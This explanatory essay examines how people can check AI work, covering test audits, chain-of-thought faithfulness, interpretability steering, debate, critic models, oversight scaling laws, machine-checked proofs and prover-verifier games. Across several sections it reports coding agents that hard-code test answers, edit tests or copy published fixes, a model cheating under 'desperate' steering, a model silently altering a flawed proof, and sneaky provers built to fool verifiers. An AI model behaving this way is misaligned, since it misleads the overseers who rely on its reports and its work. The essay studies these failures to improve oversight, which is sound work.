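# Whether people can understand and check what AI systems do, and what it costs to make AI behaviour readable

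## What there is to understand: results, actions, reasons and internal computation

In research on artificial intelligence, legibility is how easily a given reader, whether a person or another AI model, can follow an answer, an action or a piece of reasoning and tell whether it is right. It matters because people now give AI systems work that they do not redo themselves. A lawyer reads a summary instead of the contract, and a programmer accepts a code change that she has not traced line by line. Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the work, and researchers call that person, or the model that stands in for one, the evaluator. Evaluation gets harder when systems take on tasks that their users could not do, or could not do in the time they have, and the choice of what to examine then starts to matter.

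### One failing test

Suppose an online shop's software has a function that totals an order. The function comes with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with an expected value. In one test, the expected total for three notebooks at $1.95 each, with 15% off, is $4.97. The function returns $4.98 because it rounds the discounted price of each notebook to the cent before adding them. The shop's maintainer gives the problem to a coding agent, a language model that can use tools to open files, edit them and run commands, one step after another, without a person approving each step. A few minutes later, the agent reports that all tests pass.

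That message could describe two very different changes. In a real repair, the function adds the exact prices and rounds once, at the end. In a shortcut, the agent adds a line that returns 4.97 whenever an order consists of three notebooks at $1.95 each with 15% off. The test passes either way, but with the shortcut, a customer who buys four notebooks at the same discount pays $6.64 instead of the correct $6.63.

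To find out which change she has, the maintainer can look at the result (the new code and how it behaves), the actions the agent took, the reasoning it wrote down, and the numbers inside the model while it worked.

### The result and the actions

In a case this small, reading the new code is enough. Real changes can run to hundreds of lines across many files, and then people rely on the tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists what to search for when the tests pass but the work may still be bad: constants that match the expected values, chains of conditions that match exactly the test inputs, and code that behaves differently when it detects that a test is running. To confirm a suspicion, the auditor slightly changes the special-cased input and runs the code again, as in the fourth notebook.

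Passing tests are weaker evidence than many programmers assume. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites several studies to that effect, along with an estimate by the AI developer OpenAI that about 30% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), tests that agents wrote for themselves often still passed after the code was deliberately broken, for instance by replacing a function with one that does nothing. In one task, a good test would delete messages from a mailbox and confirm that the number of messages fell from three to one. The agent's tests called the right functions but gave the same result whether or not those functions worked. So a maintainer who asks the agent for more tests, and sees them all pass, may learn very little about whether the code works.

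People can also check an agent's actions. Most agents log the files they open, the commands they run and the edits they make, and some bad work is obvious from the log alone. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that searched for a problem's exact title to find someone else's published fix, and others that altered the testing software instead of fixing the bug. One agent acknowledged a rule against modifying the tests and then wrote a new file into the test folder.

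A full log makes an agent auditable, meaning that an authorised person can reconstruct afterwards what it did. The log is not enough to make the agent legible, which requires that someone can follow the plan behind the steps, including why the agent chose a particular tool or file and what it was trying to do at each stage. Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent opened the test file at step 12 and edited the function at step 15. The maintainer can reconstruct the sequence but can't tell from those two lines whether the agent made an honest repair or took the shortcut, because any competent programmer also reads a failing test before repairing the code.

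### The written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps give the model partial results to build on. This takes more computing power for each answer, but it has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then fluently justified that answer line by line. A system with one checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the bean. The first system's response shows that a model can produce a tidy justification for a wrong answer.

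In the shop example, the chain of thought might contain a remark that the expected total only makes sense if rounding comes last, or something like "let me just make the test pass", which *TestJack* gives as an example of evidence about intent. From either remark, the maintainer could learn in seconds what the log could not show. *TestJack* uses such evidence only to support other findings, never as the main ground for a verdict. This seems right for judging code, because a line that returns 4.97 for one particular order does so whatever the agent wrote about it. The chain of thought also calls for caution more generally, because it is itself an output of the model. Researchers have to measure its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the answer.

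### The activations

A language model computes its text with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units (neurons) that pass numbers from one layer to the next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works. The activations are the numbers that the units produce for a particular input, and they change with every word. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out both, but would get billions of unlabelled numbers. An optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, produced the rules that the weights encode, by making small corrections over an enormous number of examples. There is unlikely to be one weight that stands for "special-case the test", and a unit that is active during rounding may also be active during something unrelated. As Stanford's Luo Lab describes it, every component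 of the model can be inspected, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, therefore have to build their own labels and then test them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an example close to the case of the notebooks. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and recorded which patterns of activation went with each emotion word. It then tracked the pattern for "desperate" during programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task required the model to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then used a shortcut that relied on a mathematical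 property shared by the lists in the tests, so its function passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. The "desperate" pattern was weak at the start, grew after each failed attempt, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

A pattern that rises and falls with behaviour may still have nothing to do with causing it. So the researchers strengthened the pattern artificially while the model worked, a technique they call steering, and cheating became more frequent across a set of similar tasks. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" made it less frequent. The written reasoning did not always reflect the change. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and its text filled with outbursts in capital letters; when they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, and in some cases the text read as composed and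 methodical. (None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Anthropic itself points out.)

This is a developer's study of one of its own models. The calm-looking text lacked emotional tone, but a careful reader might have spotted the shortcut in it, and whether they could is the more important question for a maintainer. Still, the steering result is good evidence that something can push a model towards bad work without changing the tone of what it writes. A maintainer who rents an agent from a company that keeps its weights private, however, cannot look at the activations.

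### Understanding and evaluation

People understand an agent's work if they can say why the agent did what it did and predict what it will do next. They can do this without being able to evaluate the work, which means saying whether it is good, and the reverse is also possible.

The maintainer can evaluate the agent's work without understanding it. Suppose she writes an independent calculation, runs ten thousand random orders through both versions, and finds no disagreement. She now has excellent grounds for saying that the totals are right. But the agent has also rewritten the function that stores prices, and she doesn't know why or whether it will do the same the next time she gives it a rounding bug.

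Suppose instead that the change is four lines long, and the agent clearly explains that the expected total implies a single rounding at the end, so the function now rounds at the end. She understands everything the agent did. She could explain it to a colleague and predict that the agent would make the same repair in the code for shipping charges. But she can't tell whether the change is right, because that depends on whether the shop should round per item or per order, and she doesn't know the accounting rule. The old code may have been correct and the test wrong.

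What is worth inspecting depends partly on whether the goal is to evaluate a system or to understand it. More tests mostly help with evaluation, while examining activations mostly helps with understanding. The chain of thought can help with either if it is faithful.

### Outcome, process and training

Evaluators can also differ in which part of the work they judge. In outcome evaluation, they judge only the result, as a maintainer does who only runs the tests. In process evaluation, they judge whether each step makes sense to them, as a maintainer does who goes through the agent's steps and checks whether each was reasonable. The choice affects more than the single piece of work, because developers use evaluations to train models.

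In training, a model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL): the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Where a computer can check the output, as with a sum or a program that has tests, the check supplies the score. Most other work has no such check, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the score. In both cases the algorithm uses only the score. If training included the shop's test for three notebooks but no test for four, the shortcut and the real repair would receive the same score. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high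 score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares language models trained on grade-school arithmetic problems with feedback only on the final answer to models trained with feedback on the steps. The type of feedback made little difference to how often the final answer was wrong. In the simplest comparison, the error rate was 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% for models that learned to imitate human solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, however, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded final answers directly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. RL with a reward model lowered the figure to 5.5%, even though that reward model was trained only on final answers. The reward model's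 predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warn that it may be specific to the dataset.

An evaluator that checks only final answers will approve a right answer reached by wrong steps, which is a false positive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) names false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers, but says that its own set of mathematics problems probably exaggerates them. In its experiments, reward models trained on judgements of each step did better than those trained on outcomes at every amount of training data, though a large model supplied the judgements in this comparison in place of people.

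Human annotators are the expensive part of checking the steps in a model's reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that annotators must understand a task to mark the steps of a solution. In their study, the task was arithmetic for schoolchildren and annotators had a reference solution, but the researchers still discarded about 20% of the annotations because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

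### Three questions

The first question is whether people can judge the work at all. Almost anyone can check the price of four notebooks. We know much less about how often evaluators approve bad work when the change is long and the subject is unfamiliar, or how much another model helps them.

If developers cannot judge an AI system's work as it is, they can try to make it easier to judge, but this has drawbacks. A model that learns to give checkable answers may lose some accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. An agent that has to explain each action works more slowly. Developers may also have to forgo some training or pay for extra computation to keep a model monitorable, so that a monitor can predict misbehaviour from what the model writes. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which made an early case for building systems out of steps that people can follow, predicted that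 training on outcomes would easily outperform this approach without better infrastructure for supervising steps.

The same work raises the remaining question of whether judging a system teaches it to mislead. Feedback on outcomes may reward a model for exploiting gaps and biases in the feedback, including by deceiving the person who gives it. If the maintainer's approval were the reward and she never opened the code, the shortcut would earn that approval as easily as the honest repair. It might earn it more easily if it included a confident comment about rounding rules.

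## Testing whether people can judge the work, alone and with help

Anyone who gives work to an AI system and plans to check it assumes that checking is easier than doing the work. If the maintainer of the online shop needed as much time and knowledge to judge the agent's repair as to write one herself, she would gain little by delegating, and she could not supervise an agent that programs better than she does. Researchers disagree about how often checking is easier.

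### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who then headed OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Some of his evidence comes from computer science. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly find one. A sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. Leike adds that football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build.

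He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. However, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, and committees can also agree on the wrong decision.

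Leike himself lists exceptions, where work is harder to judge than to produce. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in the bottle, and the market is full of low-quality products. His most serious exceptions concern an author who wants to hide something. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss it in the training code. If the code may be dangerous to run and the reviewer can only read it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

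Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks such exceptions cover the cases that matter most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, he considers a proposal that people ask a powerful AI system for a plan, check it, and carry it out only if it is safe. He argues that a plan that achieves something people could not have achieved alone must draw on things the system has worked out and they have not. Without that knowledge, they can't predict where the plan leads, so they can't check it. If they can foresee all its effects, the plan is probably too weak to be worth asking for.

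Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that practical experience in research and development shows verification to be much easier than generation in virtually every field. An engineer who could never have invented a new battery can still charge and discharge it a thousand times and measure how much capacity is left.

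In the discussion that followed, critics pointed out that a checker has to judge whatever the author chose to make. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but no general method can decide for every program whether it halts. The same difficulty arises with ordinary code. A programmer who writes her own payment module can use only techniques she understands. If a contractor sends her a large block of C code instead, she has to rule out security holes in whatever techniques he used.

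Much of this disagreement is about average cases versus worst cases. Christiano's claim is about ordinary technical work, and it seems right there, because much of that work comes with a test that is easy to run and hard for bad work to pass. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for plans whose effects appear late, across the whole world, and cannot be tried on a small scale first. A checker who catches 95 out of 100 such plans when they are bad may still be far from good enough. One field can contain both kinds of work; *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. General arguments therefore settle little about a particular job, such as reviewing code changes in ten minutes each, and somebody has to measure how well the reviewers do.

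### Counting approvals of right and wrong work separately

To test evaluators, researchers choose tasks whose answers they know and the evaluators do not, then collect right and wrong answers to those tasks. The wrong answers should be mistakes that AI systems really make, since a bug planted for the experiment may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Each evaluator works under the time limit of the real job, approves or rejects each answer, and states how confident she is. The researchers then calculate the approval rates for right answers and for wrong answers, the second of which is the false positive rate.

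Suppose a test has 100 answers, half of them right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones, or 40 answers. If they also approve 40% of the wrong ones, that adds 20, and 40 of the 60 approved answers (67%) are right. If they approve 64% of the wrong ones, that adds 32, and only 40 of the 72 approved answers (56%) are right. A user then learns very little from an approval, because 50% of all the answers were right to begin with. Careless evaluators could cause this rise in approvals of wrong answers, but training a model to win their approval might also cause it.

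A short rule covers all such cases:

*odds that an approved answer is right = odds before checking × (approval rate for right answers ÷ approval rate for wrong answers)*

With rates of 80% and 40%, approval doubles the odds. With 80% and 64%, it multiplies them by 1.25. The result also depends on how good the work was to begin with:

| Right answers before checking | Right among approved, if evaluators approve 40% of wrong answers | Right among approved, if they approve 64% |
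|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 67% | 56% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

The bottom row shows why a single accuracy figure is misleading. When 90% of the work is right, an evaluator who approves everything without reading it is correct 90% of the time. A company could conclude from such a figure that its reviewers were excellent. It would discover its mistake only when it gave them harder work, on which the AI system failed more often.

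Evaluators' confidence matters because people use it to decide which answers to recheck. Suppose the evaluators were very sure about 15 of the 20 wrong answers they approved. A senior colleague who rechecks only the doubtful cases will see at most five of those wrong answers.

The test also needs enough wrong answers. With 50, a measured false positive rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%, even if every judgement is independent. Showing that some form of help lowers the rate from 40% to 30% requires several hundred wrong answers.

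### Sandwiching

Testing whether people can judge work requires known answers, which makes it hard to study work beyond human judgement. Researchers get round this by picking a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then assess how well they did. Ajeya Cotra proposed this method in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

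Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran a first version of such a test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. (Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.) Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from exams in specialised subjects and some about long texts that they did not have time to read properly. They could chat about the questions with a language model that was often wrong. People with the model did substantially better than either the model alone or people alone.

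That is encouraging because the participants had no special method. They could ask the model to explain itself, notice a contradiction and ask again. But the model had not been trained to deceive them, and its errors were accidental. The questions also came with a short list of possible answers, whereas the maintainer of the online shop gets one code change with no alternatives to compare.

### Critiques written by a model

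A more organised form of help is to have a model point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries that answered a question about a text. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, some of them deliberately misleading. Evaluators who also saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

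In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, who supports this approach, called the figure surprisingly strong for a model that was no better than people at a task people don't find hard. He also offered two explanations that would make the result less impressive. The evaluators may not have been very careful, and even a fairly weak model may be good at noticing random flaws. Under either explanation, critiques would be useful today, but there would be little reason to expect them to expose a flaw that a much more capable system has hidden well.

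The same researchers tested whether the model could detect flaws that it didn't describe. They compared how well it could recognise a bad answer with how well it could describe a flaw that a person could confirm. If it recognises many bad answers but doesn't describe what is wrong with them, evaluators are missing information that the model has. Leike reports that the gap between the two abilities was surprisingly small, which he took as good news, but that it did not shrink as models got larger.

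In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied code review, which is closer to the maintainer's problem. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just caught it in review, which gave the researchers examples for training a critic model and a record of where the bugs were. On code with natural errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of human contractors in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

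The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and an evaluator who believes such a report may reject good work. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so human review still helped.

False alarms lower the approval rate for right answers, which is another reason to count that rate separately. In the example of the 100 answers, suppose that a critic brings approvals of wrong answers down from 40% to 20%, but its false alarms bring approvals of right answers down from 80% to 60%. Of the approved answers, 75% are now right, up from 67%, but 20 of the 50 right answers are rejected, up from 10. That may be an excellent trade for a safety-critical system, but it may not be for a shop that wants its rounding bug fixed quickly.

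### Debate

Someone who gets a critique from a model has to judge the critique too. A natural remedy is to have a second model defend the work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems give opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. They hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In the shop, one agent might claim that every total is now correct, and the other might reply that an order for four notebooks gives the wrong total. The maintainer then only has to check that order instead of the entire program.

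The proposal has a counterpart in complexity theory. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single written proof. By watching a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can settle all problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is larger. Debate extends the judge's reach because the players can narrow a huge dispute down to one step that the judge can check. In a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a simple image classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two debaters chose six pixels to reveal, compared with 59.4% when the six were chosen at random.

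Real debaters, however, do not play perfectly, and some arguments do not narrow down to a single disputed step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that the honest debater is sure is wrong but cannot find the mistake in. The judge then has to choose between two confident debaters without a specific step to check.

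The one clear success in experiments with language models comes from Khan and colleagues (2024). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested debate on questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and language-model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which would make sense if the truth is easier to argue for.

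These judges, though, lacked information that the debaters supplied, which is a different problem from having all the information and being unable to follow it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, followed by a round of counter-arguments. People did about as well without the arguments.

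*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When debaters and judge had the same material, in subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, the results were mixed. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. This suggests that people who hear an AI system argue for an answer would judge it better if they also heard the opposing argument.

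The maintainer can see the agent's code but may not be able to follow it, so the mixed results are more relevant to her. Those results come from model judges, and people may do better or worse.

### When the system pulls further ahead

All of these experiments describe one gap in ability, between particular evaluators and particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On that scale, a player who is *d* points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of

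1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

This is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the gap is 400 points. The researchers rated each model's general ability and its skill in each oversight game separately, because general ability helps more in some games than in others. Below some level of ability, a model can't play a game at all, and above a higher level, more ability doesn't improve its play.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden opponents), 10.0% in a game where the overseer looks for a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

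These games are small, and their results depend on how the researchers designed them. Real AI companies can use several methods at once and inspect a system for weeks, so the results are not forecasts for them. The differences between the games are more informative. Debate worked far better than the search for a backdoor, which fits Leike's worry about code written to hide a flaw.

### More work than reviewers can read

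So far, the evaluator has had one piece of work and enough time to look at it. But a company that uses AI systems to write code may soon have more changes than its reviewers can judge, even if they can judge any single change well.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody normally approves before it is merged. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled. Total pull requests more than tripled because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

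The reviewers did not double the attention they gave. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, before and after, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Other changes no longer reached a human reviewer at all:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
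| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number without review grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow up an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem. A one-cent rounding error could stay in the shop's code for years without leading to a reversal. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

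Reviewers were still examining the AI-written code that reached them. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. But there was too much code for reviewers to handle, and the company kept pace by letting some of it skip human review. The study covers one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limits on spending for them, so other firms may see the effect later or in a weaker form.

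An automated reviewer can read every change, but we can't tell from the company's records whether it approves bad work less often than a tired human does. That again requires the test with known answers, which the records don't provide.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics, unlike most fields, has a way to check work without a person reading all of it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to read it to know that the theorem holds. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematicians were asking about, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and leaves no gaps marked for later. For many theorems, that means reading about a page of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of argument.

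In August 2026, OpenAI used this method for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its models produced the arguments, and its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, which an unreleased model had largely written. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might have problems.

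A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised another 14. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with the discovery that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed it to an internal audit.

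A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple algebraic example. They wrote a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. The theorem is true, and the model returned a valid proof of it, but only after silently correcting the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1).

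Something similar happened on a much larger scale with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, the company announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, within a finite time. According to company figures reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, AI agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalise and check it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean version. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five because it reaches the estimate by a different calculation. The Lean version also states a bound on the effect of pressure in a different form and argues for it differently.

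None of this shows that the theorem is false. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says that the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two different proofs. But the written paper, from which mathematicians hope to learn why the result is true, still needs ordinary peer review. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably translate arbitrary mathematical prose into Lean without changing its meaning, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether a program halts. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a person comparing one paper with one piece of code.

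In that comparison, the researchers told a model, GPT-6 Astra, that they were worried about a particular lemma and asked it for discrepancies. After three and a half minutes, it pointed to the extra derivative and gave the relevant lines of code. Model-written criticism worked well here on material far harder than summaries, but its users were experts who had already picked out the lemma and could confirm the answer.

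Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, had a less conclusive experience with the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), she recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results. The reply described the result as "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it before a complete expert audit. Only that audit can show whether the reply was correct or a false alarm of the kind that McAleese and colleagues found in code reviews.

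Such experts are few, and the writing can make checking harder for them. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even small collections take time to check. OpenAI shared attempts at ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

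Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. He has a good reason, because readers who see only the released papers cannot work out what share of them is wrong. The company submitted about 4,000 problems to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the attempts are right, and that the company's filter approves 90% of those and 2% of the other 3,700. The company then releases 270 right results and 74 wrong ones, so more than a fifth of the released results are wrong despite the strict filter.

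Experts may have to check the most ambitious claims before anyone else can see the work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Even a proof that passes such a check can leave mathematicians without an explanation. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes a number theorist whose work became easier after OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proof had not yet passed review. He was glad to have the result but said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

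## Asking for answers that can be checked, and the accuracy it costs

Critics, debaters and proof assistants help people check what a model has written, but a developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Researchers at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in 2024. People could judge the resulting solutions well, but the model got about 20 percentage points fewer problems right than one trained only to be correct. Two researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, have since proposed a way to avoid that loss.

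### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large language model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes a step-by-step solution to a word problem, and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The researchers wanted the prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier to reject any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Cem Anil and colleagues had introduced games of this kind in 2021 and tried them on toy problems.

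Each round trains the verifier first, then keeps its weights fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. In the first round, the verifier trains on solutions that the prover wrote before the game, half of them correct and half wrong, and learns to score the correct ones higher. A randomly chosen instruction gives the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, the prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

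The sneaky prover soon finds wrong solutions that score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then go back to their original weights for the next round, but the verifier's training data includes solutions from the earlier rounds. The old tricks stop working, so the sneaky prover takes longer each round to find new ones, and training ends when it can't find any.

The exact reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem. For example:

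| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scored 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, scored 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right or wrong, scored below average | −1 | −1 |

Oddly, in the helpful role, a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly earns a better reward (−0.6) than a right one that it rates poorly (−1). Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

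The sneaky prover's tricks did become subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, then correctly calculates 5 × 15 = 75, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will approve it.

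### Why the verifier has to be weaker

The verifier stands in for a person who could not have solved the problem alone. If the verifier could solve every problem itself, it could check the final answer against its own without reading the steps, and the prover would get no extra reward for writing clearly.

In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. The game ran much the same way with verifiers up to about 16 times larger, but failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier did not become harder to mislead from one round to the next, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can anticipate the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

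A verifier can also be too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with many sentences about defining useful notation, and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The researchers can't rule out that better-tuned training would have fixed the problems at both extremes of verifier size. Still, a developer using this method has to find a verifier of the right size, and may have to find a new one for each stronger model.

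### What happened to accuracy and to people's judgement

For comparison, the researchers took the same starting model, which had some training on human-written derivations, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were mostly unintelligible.

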